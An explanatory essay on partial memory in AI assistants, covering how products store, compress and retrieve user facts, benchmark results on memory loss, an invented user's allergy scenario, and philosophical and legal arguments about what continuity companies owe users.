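# What an AI assistant owes its users when it remembers only part of what they said

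## What partial memory is, and what continuity means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. At first, these assistants started every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a user who explained her job on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Since 2024, their developers have added features that give them partial memory, which means that only some of what a user said carries over to later conversations.

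Partial memory leaves users less sure what to repeat than total forgetting did. When an assistant forgets everything, users soon notice and repeat whatever matters. But a user whose assistant remembers her name and her deadline has little basis for guessing whether it also remembers her drug allergy. What the assistant, or the company that runs it, owes her depends first on what happens when an assistant "remembers" something.

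### What the model reads

A language model keeps nothing between conversations by itself. *Conversation state*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, describes each request to the company's models as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. For the model to respond sensibly to "Orange", the developer's program has to send the "knock knock" and the "Who's there?" along with it. The program resends the whole exchange at every turn, and chat apps do much the same out of the user's sight.

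A model's context window is the text it can read at one moment. Text outside the window has no effect on the reply. Anthropic, in *Context windows*, compares the window to working memory and says its recent Claude models can hold up to one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for several long novels. A bigger window lets a single conversation run longer, but as the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, it provides no storage from one session to the next. A model can also fail to use text inside its window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, and another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), concludes that a fact's presence in the window does not guarantee that the model can retrieve it.

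When a conversation outgrows the context window, an app can drop the oldest text first or use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version for developers that starts by default once the input passes 150,000 tokens. The model writes a summary, and on later requests the system drops every message that came before it. By default, the model is prompted to include anything that would help it make progress on the task, such as the current state and the next steps. A remark unrelated to the task has no obvious place in such a summary. People also can't always check what was kept. OpenAI describes its own compacted record as opaque and not meant for human readers.

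A product that carries information across conversations must store it outside the model. A memory store is a set of notes about a user that the product puts into the context window of later conversations. Retrieval is a search of past conversations or notes for passages relevant to the current request. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an article for the law firm ZwillGen, gives the example of a user who asks for dinner recommendations. The system may retrieve an old note about her gluten allergy even though she didn't mention it in her request.

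Loomba and Leong stress that telling an assistant something almost never changes the model itself. What a model learned in training is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these stay the same while people chat with it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares machine memory with human memory, distinguishes between memory in the parameters, in the context window and in external storage. Partial memory is mostly a matter of what gets saved from the context window to external storage, and which of those saved items are later brought back.

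### Four things people call remembering

People use the word "remember" for four different arrangements, and a fact can be present in one of them and missing from the others.

The simplest form of continuity is within the present conversation. If a user states her budget and the assistant respects it ten messages later, no memory feature is involved, because the budget is still in the context window.

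The memory store consists of saved notes, which exist independently of the conversations they came from. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it, and that deleting the saved memory does not change the chat.

Search of past chats looks through the old conversations themselves. Claude offers it on paid plans, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* treats it as a separate feature from memory, with its own switch. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context seems likely to improve the answer. If no search runs, a fact can sit in an old chat for a year without being retrieved, even though a search could find it.

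Retained logs are records that the company keeps for purposes such as safety and debugging, and the assistant may be unable to read them. For example, Claude's incognito chats on workplace plans add nothing to memory and Claude cannot search them, but Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days and the employer can export them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A user may therefore wrongly assume that the assistant can read something because the company still has it on file.

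Users both overestimate and underestimate how long an assistant remembers. One programmer in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) asked a model to repeat an earlier message, and the model replied that it kept nothing from one interaction to the next. A substantial group of interviewees in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that memory lasts only within a single dialogue, and some of them opened new chats to "reset" an assistant that had got stuck. A new chat doesn't fully reset an assistant if its notes carry over.

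### From a blank slate to automatic memory

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024) and launched it more widely in April under the name "saved memories". Two years later, in *Dreaming*, OpenAI compared this version to a person "who took a few notes, but still forgot everything that wasn't written down".

Users asked for few of those notes. OpenAI had announced at the outset that ChatGPT could pick up details by itself. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained them under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries. A search of the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget" found an explicit request in 84 cases, about 4%. Word matching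 misses requests in unusual phrasing, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result substantially. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and likewise found that ChatGPT had made over 95% of entries unasked.

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. It does this through a background process OpenAI calls dreaming, which compiles notes from them. Claude became able to search past chats in August 2025, but at first did so only when the user asked, as Engadget reported in *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to*. Automatic memory reached all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*. In June 2026 OpenAI released a rebuilt version of dreaming that also updates old notes, changing "going to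 Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026", for example. Since August 2026 Claude has written its notes, sorted by topic, during the conversation instead of summarising afterwards, as Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

Memory stores have grown and users now do less to fill them, but the stores remain partial. OpenAI still cautions that memory does not retain every detail from every conversation.

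### Three kinds of continuity

Medicine has had this problem for much longer, because a patient may see many professionals who each hold a piece of her story. Its word for what she needs from them is continuity. The standard account comes from Haggerty, Reid and colleagues (2003), in *Continuity of care*, a review that three Canadian health research and policy bodies commissioned because the different branches of medicine used the word in different ways. The reviewers identified 2,439 documents, reviewed 583 of them, and found the same three kinds of continuity in every discipline:

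- *Informational continuity* is "the use of information on past events and personal circumstances" to make present care fit the individual. Facts carry over.
- *Management continuity* is a consistent and coherent approach to a health condition that still responds to the patient's changing needs. Plans carry over.
- *Relational continuity* is an ongoing therapeutic relationship between a patient and one or more providers. One party comes to know the other.

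The nursing review *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* notes that the scheme is still widely used. The scheme applies fairly well to assistants, though the fit is imperfect.

Informational continuity requires that the information be used. A chart that nobody opens gives a patient no continuity, and a stored note that never reaches the context window likewise gives a user none.

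Haggerty and colleagues also insist that continuity is something the patient experiences, and that care pathways and case management alone do not amount to it. This idea needs care when applied to assistants, because a fluent, friendly reply that mentions a user's dog can feel continuous even when facts that bear on her safety are missing. The full definition rules this out by requiring care to be consistent with the patient's medical needs and personal context as well as to feel connected.

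Relational continuity applies least easily to AI assistants. Loomba and Leong hold that an assistant that "remembers" someone is rereading earlier content, not advancing a relationship. That may be right, but the absence of a single persisting mind doesn't settle it, because Haggerty and colleagues observe that a patient's relationship in mental health care is typically with a team. The harder question is whether anything on the assistant's side comes to know the user at all, or whether she is getting only informational continuity in a warm tone.

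According to the review, medical records tend to cover the patient's condition, while her preferences, values and circumstances are mostly kept in the memory of the clinicians who see her. Claude's default settings do nearly the reverse, keeping working style and communication preferences and leaving out health unless the user opts in. Products differ in what they keep, and practice differs from policy. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to, yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants.

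### One user, four conversations

Ruth is an invented user, a school librarian who talks to the same assistant over one spring. In March she asks for help with a camping trip and, while going through the first-aid kit, mentions that she is allergic to penicillin. In April, in a conversation that started with insomnia, she writes that she has thought of suicide. The assistant answers with concern and gives her the number of a crisis line. A week later she says things are a little better, though she has not told anyone else. The assistant ends that conversation with "I'll check in with you about this next time."

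In May she opens a fourth conversation. She has an infected tooth, and the dentist cannot see her until Monday. She has some amoxicillin left over from her brother's illness and a box of strong painkillers from an old operation, and she asks whether she can take both.

Everything from the earlier conversations is relevant here. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, a supply of strong painkillers is dangerous for someone who was recently thinking of suicide, and this conversation is the "next time" mentioned earlier.

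| From earlier conversations | Full memory | Partial memory | Empty memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy (March) | The allergy, and when she mentioned it | "Enjoys camping" | Nothing |
| Thoughts of suicide (April) | What she said, and when | "Has had trouble sleeping" | Nothing |
| "I'll check in with you" (a week later) | The promise, and what it was about | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everyday details | All of them | Her name, her job, a liking for short answers | Nothing |

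If the assistant's memory is empty, a careful assistant asks about allergies before it discusses antibiotics, and Ruth has every reason to answer fully because she can see that it knows nothing about her. With the partial memory in the table, it may greet her by name, ask whether her toothache is keeping her awake and keep its answer short, as she prefers. It can still ask about allergies, but if it doesn't, Ruth could reasonably suppose that it already knows about hers. The assistant needs a full memory to warn her off the amoxicillin unprompted, recognize that the painkillers might be a danger to her, and ask how she has been. Even then, the model has to use what is in its context window, and Ruth may not want it to bring up what she said in April when she asks about a tooth.

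The partial column shows one possibility among several. Ruth's three important items can each survive or vanish, which gives eight combinations, six of them partial. A search prompted by teeth and antibiotics could well find the allergy and miss the April conversation. A store could also keep a distorted version. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory turned passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits, so Ruth's note might read "has depression", which she never said. The promise is probably the most likely of the three to be lost, because the assistant made it and the notes are mostly about the user. Losing the allergy is a failure of informational continuity, and losing the promise is a failure of management continuity. Ruth might describe either loss in relational terms, saying that the assistant she confided in does not know her. The company may still hold all four conversations,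 word for word, on its servers.

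## How assistants store facts, and where they lose them

The assistant can take Ruth's penicillin allergy into account in May only if some system carries her remark from March, or a version of it, into the new conversation. Products do this in several ways, and each loses different information.

### Six ways to keep a fact

Saved notes, rewritten profiles, topic files and searches of old chats carry facts between conversations, while compaction works inside one long conversation. A compressed cache holds the model's internal working data instead of readable text, and matters mostly for assistants that run on a user's phone or laptop.

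| Arrangement | What triggers storage | What it discards | How a stale fact gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes (ChatGPT since 2024) | A strong cue in the conversation | Remarks without such a cue | The user deletes or replaces the note |
| Rewritten profile (ChatGPT's dreaming) | A background process that goes through many chats | Details the process leaves out of the profile | The process updates it, or the user enters a correction |
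| Topic files (Claude since August 2026) | The model's judgement during the chat, or a request | Whatever the model does not think worth saving, and sensitive topics by default | The user edits the file or tells Claude in a chat |
| Search of past chats (Claude, Gemini) | Nothing beyond keeping the chat | Nothing at first; losses come when a search misses | The newer statement has to outrank the older one |
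| Compaction | A conversation that approaches a length limit | Whatever the summary omits | The user states the fact again |
| Compressed cache | A cache that outgrows its share of the device's memory | Pieces of text with low scores | The user states the fact again; nobody can edit the cache |

OpenAI now says its original saved memories depended on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. Dash and colleagues found an explicit instruction behind only about 4% of entries, so most cues must have been something else. Remarks without a cue weren't saved. Saved notes also stayed the same until someone changed them. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of two notes that could both be stored, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

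Dreaming doesn't wait for a cue, so it is more likely to save a remark made in passing. It also automatically updates facts that stop being true at a known time, like a trip in July, but an allergy has no end date. If a clinic tested Ruth and found that she could take penicillin after all, her profile would change only if she mentioned the result and the process picked it up, or if she corrected the profile herself. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, she can type a correction or highlight the passage that is wrong. She can also choose "Don't mention this again", but that only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less and doesn't remove the source.

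Claude's topic files can be updated immediately. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions once that a deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts from the new date. The older system, which some enterprise customers still have, refreshes a single summary every 24 hours. With topic files, one correction reaches every later conversation, and presumably one mistake does too. The default settings exclude health, so Claude would not create a file for Ruth's allergy. If she changed the setting in April, Claude would not go back and save what she said in March.

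Claude could also lose facts during the change of systems. Anthropic told users that if they thought Claude had forgotten something in the move, they could export their old memory until September 9, 2026, and paste the missing part back in. This helps only users who notice that something is missing.

Search keeps the full wording of everything the user said, including statements the user later corrected, so it may bring back the old statement, the correction, or both. Claude's searches of past chats appear in the conversation as a separate step, with links to the chats it used. In August 2025, Google announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that the Gemini app would remember "key details and preferences" from past chats by default, at first with one model and in selected countries. A later Google post, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*,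 extended the setting to all users in Canada. Google doesn't say whether Gemini searches old chats when a question arrives or works from notes it made beforehand, which can omit things that a search could still find.

The same weakness is worse in compaction, because each new compaction summarises the last summary. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system designed to address this problem. The system stores short cards, each linked to the conversation it came from, and reopens that conversation when a card seems to have too little detail to answer the question. The paper gives code, detailed plans and structured outputs as examples of what a short card cannot preserve, and users may well want these back word for word.

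### Five points of loss

A fact can disappear at five points between the moment a user states it and the reply that ought to reflect it. Ruth's allergy could go missing at any of them:

1. *Never written.* She mentions it while packing a first-aid kit. The system treats the conversation as one about camping and saves nothing about penicillin.
2. *Compressed away.* The system writes a note, "allergic to penicillin", but a later rewrite shortens several notes to "careful about health when travelling".
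3. *Overwritten or stale.* Ruth writes that amoxicillin "was fine", meaning for her brother, and the system replaces the allergy note with one that says she tolerates it. The opposite error leaves the allergy on file after a clinic has ruled it out.
4. *Not retrieved.* The note is intact, but her question about a tooth prompts no search, or the search ranks other notes higher.
5. *Retrieved but ignored.* The note is in the context window, and the model fails to connect amoxicillin with penicillin.

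Small losses at each point add up quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fact has a 0.9 chance of getting past each point, given that it got past the ones before:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

A system that does well at every step still fails about four times in ten. Each 0.9 is the chance that a step succeeds given that the fact survived the earlier ones, so the multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent. Perfecting one step doesn't help much. If writing never failed and the other four steps stayed at 0.9, the result would be 0.66. To reach 0.9 overall, every step would need to succeed about 98% of the time. Ruth has three things that matter: her allergy, what she said in April and the promise. If each is kept or lost independently, the chance that all three survive is 0.59 cubed, or about 0.21.

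Adding a second way to find facts helps more. Suppose a product keeps notes and also searches old chats, and the search finds half of the facts that the notes lose. The overall chance of recalling a fact then rises from 0.59 to about 0.80. This is a good reason to keep the original conversation available even when the notes are good, though it also gives users who want something forgotten a reason to worry.

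The real chances aren't all near 0.9, and they differ a great deal from step to step.

### What never gets written

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of memory separately. It checks what a system has stored after each session, then whether it has updated old entries, and then whether it can answer questions. Most memory tests score only the answer to a question asked at the end, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any step. The dataset follows 20 simulated users whose careers, health and tastes change over the years, in about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, and marks nearly 15,000 facts that a system ought to store. Human annotators checked over half of the sessions and judged about 96% of what they checked to be correct.

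The test covered six memory systems that developers can add to a model: Mem0 in two versions, Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. It did not cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Chen, Niu and colleagues could measure how well five of the six stored facts. On the standard dataset, four of those stored between 15% and 43% of the facts they should have, and MemOS stored 74%. The systems did better when the score gave more weight to important facts. Mem0's score, for example, rose from 43% to 65%, so the facts it left out were to some extent the less important ones.

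Some systems stored less when the history was longer. A second version of the dataset pads each user's history with irrelevant conversation until it reaches about a million tokens. On this version, Mem0 stored only 3% of what it should have, while MemOS rose to 82%. But a system that saves nearly everything also saves the assistant's mistakes as facts about the user. The dialogues contain plausible falsehoods that the assistant states and the user never confirms. MemOS kept these out of its store only 45% of the time on the standard dataset and 29% on the longer one. Memobase kept out 81% and 85%, but stored only 15% and 6% of what it should have.

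Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, so its first place should be treated with some caution. Regardless of the ranking, most of the systems missed more than half of what they should have stored, so the loss was already large before anyone asked a question.

### What compression removes: the allergy study

The clearest experiment on compression covers a situation almost identical to Ruth's. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, a Duke University study, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that run on the user's own device, where privacy is easier to protect but memory is scarce.

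As a model processes a conversation, it computes a set of numbers for every token and stores them in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. For the model in the study, the cache takes up 56 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, which the researchers equate with roughly a month of use, it fills 5.7 gigabytes, more than the 3.8 gigabytes needed for a compressed copy of the model. The device therefore has to drop part of the cache. An eviction policy determines which part, usually using attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier piece of text as it processes a later one.

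In earlier tests, good policies could keep personal facts while dropping 80% of the cache, but those tests compressed the conversation together with the final question. Choosing what to keep is easy when the question, such as "What am I allergic to?", is already available. A real assistant has to compress the conversation before the user asks the question. Zhu and colleagues hid the question until after compression and changed nothing else.

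PA-Bench is a test consisting of 100 conversations, each 30 rounds long. The user asks for reminders, weather reports and shopping lists, and mentions two facts, one in round 3 and one in round 16. There are six kinds of fact: a drug allergy, a medication, a doctor, an emergency contact, a forbidden food and an appointment. The question that requires the fact comes at the end.

With the whole cache available, the model recalled the facts 97% of the time. With only 20% of the cache and the question hidden, recall under the two policies that had done best with the question visible fell from 83% and 87% to 1% and 0%. The other three policies had never exceeded 9%, and they fell to 0%. None of the five kept any part of the cache that held the facts.

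The collapse was so complete because the cache had little room for anything between the start of the conversation and the most recent messages. The study divides the cache into blocks of eight tokens, and a typical conversation has about 161 blocks. A 20% budget keeps 32. About 25 of those automatically go to the start of the conversation, which models need to work properly, and to the most recent messages. That leaves about 7 blocks, or 4% of the conversation, for everything else. H2O, the policy that rated the facts most highly, scores each piece of text by the total attention it has received since it appeared. It ranked the blocks with the health fact between 16th and 59th, above most of the conversation but well below the top 7.

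Zhu and colleagues then raised the budget:

| Share of cache kept | Blocks kept | Places left for the policy to fill | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | about 7 | 0% |
| 40% | 64 | 39 | 43% |
| 60% | 96 | 71 | 80% |
| 80% | 128 | 103 | 96.5% |

With 39 places, the policy covers part of the range of ranks where the fact sits, and recall partly recovers. With 71 places it should cover the whole range, but a fifth of the facts are still missing, so the ranks presumably vary more between conversations than "16 to 59" suggests. At 80%, nearly all the facts are there, but the device saves very little memory.

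People tend to mention an allergy in passing, and the model treats it as no more important than the shopping list. In a more artificial version of the test, which planted emphatic facts among bland filler, H2O recalled 17% at the 20% budget. The researchers also tried two ways around the problem. Recall was 9% when a model guessed a likely future question and the policy used that guess, and 1% when more blocks were kept at lower numerical precision.

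A separate memory store did much better. Zhu and colleagues used one simple prompt to have the same model write down lasting facts about the user, then added those notes back when the question arrived. The model recalled the allergy in 51% of cases. In all the other cases, it had not picked out the allergy as worth noting, and the compressed cache no longer held it. The store had moved the loss from the second of the five points to the first. This is still progress, since a user can read a list of notes and see that her allergy isn't on it, which she can't do with a cache.

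In 196 of 198 failures, the model asked the user to supply the fact again, and it never made up a different drug or contact. That is about the best way to fail, and it puts the assistant close to Ruth's empty-memory case. But the test questions called for the missing fact, so the gap was obvious. Ruth's question is about two medicines and a tooth and doesn't mention allergies, so a model that has lost the fact has to raise the subject itself. HaluMem's results are also less reassuring, since its memory systems led to wrong or made-up answers to between 15% and 30% of questions, in addition to the questions that went unanswered because the memory was missing.

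The study ran PA-Bench on only one model, which has seven billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading assistants. The researchers repeated only the more artificial test on two other small models. The conversations come from templates in which the user states each fact once, whereas real people repeat themselves and return to a subject. The researchers compressed each conversation once, which probably makes the policies look better than they would on a real device, where compression would happen repeatedly. They also left out several newer methods that need extra training or an extra pass over the text. The 0 to 1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT or Claude forgets an allergy. Those products keep the original chats on a server, and a system that reads the old text after the question arrives can know what to look for. But the underlying difficulty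 applies to every note, profile and summary, because each has to be written before anyone knows which detail will matter.

### What goes stale

An assistant has to update its stored facts when the user's life changes. HaluMem's second stage tested this, and five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates they should have made. On the standard dataset, the share of missed updates ranged from 37% for MemOS to 94% for Memobase. The systems made wrong updates in under 2% of cases, but Chen, Niu and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength, because so few updates reached that stage. Most of the failures began earlier, when the systems did not store the original fact. For example, a system that never recorded that a user's health was good has no entry to revise when she reports that it has got worse.

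A missed update is more dangerous than an ordinary gap if the old entry survives, because the assistant then has a wrong fact to work from. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a test that measures how often this happens. It simulates ten professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. In the quarterly version, each has about 2,000 sessions, and 37% of the changes to what the system should remember are updates or deletions.

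Ordinary scoring checks whether the right facts appear in an answer. Memora also checks whether the answer leaves out the facts that have ceased to be true. The score for a question is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

where MPA is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, FAA is the share of outdated facts that it properly leaves out, and λ is the outdated facts' share of all the items that the question checks. Say that a question has three current facts to include and one outdated fact to avoid. An answer that contains all four scores 1 on the ordinary measure. On this one it scores 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0.75. The penalty is fairly mild. An assistant that lists Ruth's current medicines correctly and adds one that her doctor stopped would keep three quarters of the marks, although the extra medicine might be the only part of the answer that could hurt her.

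Uddin and colleagues tested six add-on memory systems, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. The deduction for outdated facts grew from 18 points over a week to 29.5 over three months, out of 300 points for three kinds of task. The systems also recalled fewer correct facts over the longer period, so the share of their marks lost to outdated facts grew faster, from an average of about an eighth to more than a quarter. A longer history gave the systems more old facts, and they didn't reliably discard the outdated ones.

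Four general models showed the opposite trend. They had no memory store and read as much of the raw history as would fit in their context windows. Without extended reasoning, their deduction shrank from 32.6 to 17.8 points. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the context window. Much of the longer history didn't fit, so the models had fewer outdated facts to repeat, but also fewer current ones. A memory system can therefore score well on avoiding outdated facts by remembering little.

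The researchers also read 75 wrong answers by hand, 25 for each kind of task. Of the 25 bad recommendations, 16 came from outdated preferences. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the system suggested a historical biography. The conversations are simulated, and the people in them announce changes more clearly than real users do, so Uddin and colleagues expect real conversations to be harder. Someone who stops taking a medicine may just stop mentioning it, which leaves a system no statement to act on.

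### What the system has and does not use

A fact can be stored, correct and up to date, and still have no effect on the reply. One reason is that the assistant fails to retrieve it. In Memora, 18 of the 25 wrong answers to simple recall questions came from retrieving only some of the relevant items. For example, a project summary included the aims and deadlines but left out the collaborators and the risk assessment, which the user had added later. All 25 errors on reasoning questions also involved incomplete retrieval. In one case, an assistant that had retrieved only some of a month's expenses told the user she was within budget without calculating what remained.

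Product design also limits what an assistant can recall. In Claude, each project, a workspace that groups related chats, has its own memory, and a search inside a project covers only that project. This keeps a client's details out of chats about a family holiday, but it also means Claude can't retrieve an allergy mentioned in a "Camping" project when Ruth asks about her tooth outside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing over longer tasks, shares memory with chat when it runs in the cloud and has no memory when it runs on the user's computer.

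It is harder to measure how often a model fails to use a fact that is in its context window, but *JustMem* offers some evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, the complete conversation history before each of 500 questions. Nothing could have been lost in storage or search, but the model still got only 77% right. Their own memory system, which picked out short, relevant notes instead, got 83% right with a small fraction of the text. Irrelevant text seems to make it harder for the model to use the relevant text.

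In the same test, their system's search found 96% of the evidence that the questions required, and the model answered about 83% of the questions correctly. An older system, A-Mem, found 92% and answered 72%. The first figure counts pieces of evidence and the second counts questions, so the gap between them is not exactly the share of facts that the model retrieved and ignored. On another dataset, a system called MemoryOS found only 42% of the evidence but answered 65% of the questions correctly. Some of the missing answers may also reflect notes that were too short to contain the detail. Still, the results suggest that good retrieval leaves a sizeable share of errors in place, at least with a small model. Larger models probably make fewer of these errors, and a strong model should easily connect amoxicillin with penicillin once it has the note.

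### How much ChatGPT recalls

For its June 2026 release, OpenAI compared three generations of ChatGPT's memory on prompts that require facts about the user, and scored whether the reply used the right context. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports scores of 41.5% for the saved memories of 2024, 67.9% for saved memories combined with early dreaming in 2025, and 82.8% for the current version. It also reports a rise from 9.4% to 75.1% on questions whose right answer changes over time.

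This is a large improvement in two years. The gain on time-sensitive questions is more striking because the systems in HaluMem and Memora handled change so poorly. If the same share of facts were lost at each of the five points, the overall figures would correspond to about 84% success at each point in 2024 and 96% in 2026. The real losses are surely uneven, and we can't locate them from a single overall score.

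The comparison also doesn't show how likely ChatGPT is to remember Ruth's allergy. OpenAI's examples are underwater camera equipment, a trip to Singapore, vegetarian meals and a takeaway dinner. Users bring up such things often and at length, which gives a background process many chances to catch them, but Ruth mentioned penicillin only once, in a conversation about tents. The comparison is also limited to the paid Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI says that it had to cut the computing needed for dreaming to about a fifth to offer the feature to free users, and that the savings also let it give paying users more memory capacity. What ChatGPT remembers about a user may therefore depend partly on how much she pays.

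## Why an assistant might owe continuity, and who would owe it

A product can forget Ruth's allergy without wronging her, since products often disappoint people who were owed nothing better. There are four main reasons to think someone did owe her continuity: she relied on it, the assistant promised it, the assistant had taken on a role of care, or honesty required it. Each supports a somewhat different duty. All four assume that forgetting can wrong someone, which is itself open to doubt.

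### Whether forgetting can wrong someone

Forgetting sometimes causes outrage, even though nobody chooses to forget and people mostly blame one another for what they choose to do. In *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), the philosopher Avishai Margalit discusses an army officer who, in a newspaper interview, could not recall the name of a soldier killed under his command. Margalit distinguishes thick relations, such as those with family and friends, from thin relations, which connect people simply as human beings. Thick relations rest on a shared past, and remembering someone is part of caring about her. Thin relations involve few duties of memory, mainly to remember atrocities.

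On this view the assistant probably owes Ruth no remembrance. If Loomba and Leong are right that it only rereads old text, the assistant and Ruth have no shared past of the kind Margalit means. Jeffrey Blustein's *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008) suggests another basis for a duty to remember, because it connects memory with taking responsibility for one's own past. Someone who has forgotten what she promised to do can't easily answer for it. This applies better to the assistant's "I'll check in with you about this next time" than to Ruth's allergy, since only the promise is part of the assistant's own past.

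Philosophers disagree about what makes someone blameworthy for forgetting. One approach traces the blame to an earlier choice. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith considers a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he had not read the journal article that would have warned him. If he is to blame, the obvious reason is his earlier decision not to read it. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she sorts out trouble at her children's school. She seems to have made no such decision. Angela Smith, in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), argues that forgetting a close friend's birthday can deserve criticism without any earlier choice, because what people remember reflects what they think important.

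The tracing approach suits assistants unusually well because somebody decided which topics the memory store leaves out, how often it updates and how long a summary can be, and usually tested the results. Angela Smith's approach is harder to apply. A company may exclude health information by default because it respects users' interest in being forgotten, even though a store that keeps Ruth's preference for short answers and drops her allergy seems to reflect bad priorities.

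It also matters which duty is at stake. Suppose that a friend with a poor memory agrees to water Ruth's plants. He might owe her any of these:

- *A duty to remember.* He fails if the plants go unwatered because he forgot, however hard he tried.
- *A duty to take precautions.* He has to write it down or set an alarm. If he does and the alarm breaks, he has done what he owed.
- *A duty to warn.* He has to tell her that he may forget, so that she can remind him or ask someone else.

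The memory tests show that no current system could meet a strict duty to remember everything, and it makes little sense to demand the impossible. That objection doesn't apply to the duties to take precautions and to warn. But a warning leaves Ruth to do the remembering, and if it is general ("memory may miss some details"), she won't know which details to repeat.

### Reliance

In *Promises and Practices* (1990) and *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a leading account of what people owe to those whose expectations they raise. His Principle D, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, requires people to take due care not to give others "reasonable but false expectations" of their future conduct if they have good reason to believe that those others would lose significantly by relying on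 those expectations. Under Principle L, on loss prevention, anyone who has intentionally or negligently created an expectation about their own conduct, and has good reason to believe that the other person will lose significantly if it isn't met, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

The argument for continuity then goes as follows:

1. By advertising memory, and by building an assistant that greets Ruth by name, the company leads her to expect that the assistant will take account of what she has told it.
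2. Her expectation is reasonable.
3. The assistant will sometimes fail to meet it.
4. The company has good reason to believe that some users will lose significantly when this happens.
5. So the company must take due care not to create false expectations of this kind and, where it has created them, take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

Premises 3 and 4 are hard to dispute, so a company would do better to attack premise 2 by pointing to its warnings. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, the philosopher Alexander Brown discusses two cases about public bodies that suggest when a warning is good enough. In one, Italian investors had expected the European Central Bank to go on accepting Greek government bonds as collateral. A court rejected their claim, partly because the bank had stated unequivocally that it could not control what they were counting on. In the other, an English council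 knew for about a year that a woman was using public money to employ her son as a carer, against its policy, and did nothing. An ombudsman found that the family had developed a legitimate expectation. A company that knows users are relying on memory in risky ways, and corrects them only with a sentence on a help page, looks more like the council.

Brown also raises a better objection to Premise 1. He thinks that public agencies have a special duty to stop people from forming unreliable expectations, but that we ordinarily can't blame a business for failing to warn us that its behaviour may change. If Ruth simply assumed that the assistant would remember, the company may not be to blame. But the company gave her reason to assume it by building a feature, calling it memory and having the assistant mention what it had kept. Brown's objection is stronger when a company's assistant never mentions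 earlier conversations.

American contract law has a partial parallel in Section 90 of the Restatement, an influential summary of that law. Under the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a promise is binding if the promisor should expect it to induce "action or forbearance", it does induce this, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Partial memory induces a kind of forbearance in Ruth, who refrains from repeating herself. Unlike Scanlon's principles D and L, however, Section 90 requires a promise.

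These principles also don't require the assistant to remember. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes on Scanlon, points out that someone bound by them may warn the other person or compensate her for the loss. Compensation is a poor remedy for an allergic reaction. But in May the assistant could prevent the reaction by asking Ruth whether she has any allergies, even if it had lost every note about her.

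### Promise

"I'll check in with you about this next time" sounds like a promise, and promises are stricter. Scanlon's Principle F, on fidelity, has six conditions:

1. A leads B, voluntarily and intentionally, to expect A to do X, unless B consents to A's not doing it.
2. A knows that B wants assurance of this.
3. A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has succeeded.
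4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

If all six hold, A must do X unless B consents to A not doing it or A has a special justification. A human friend would very probably meet all six if they said the same words to Ruth after hearing that she had told nobody else about her suicidal thoughts.

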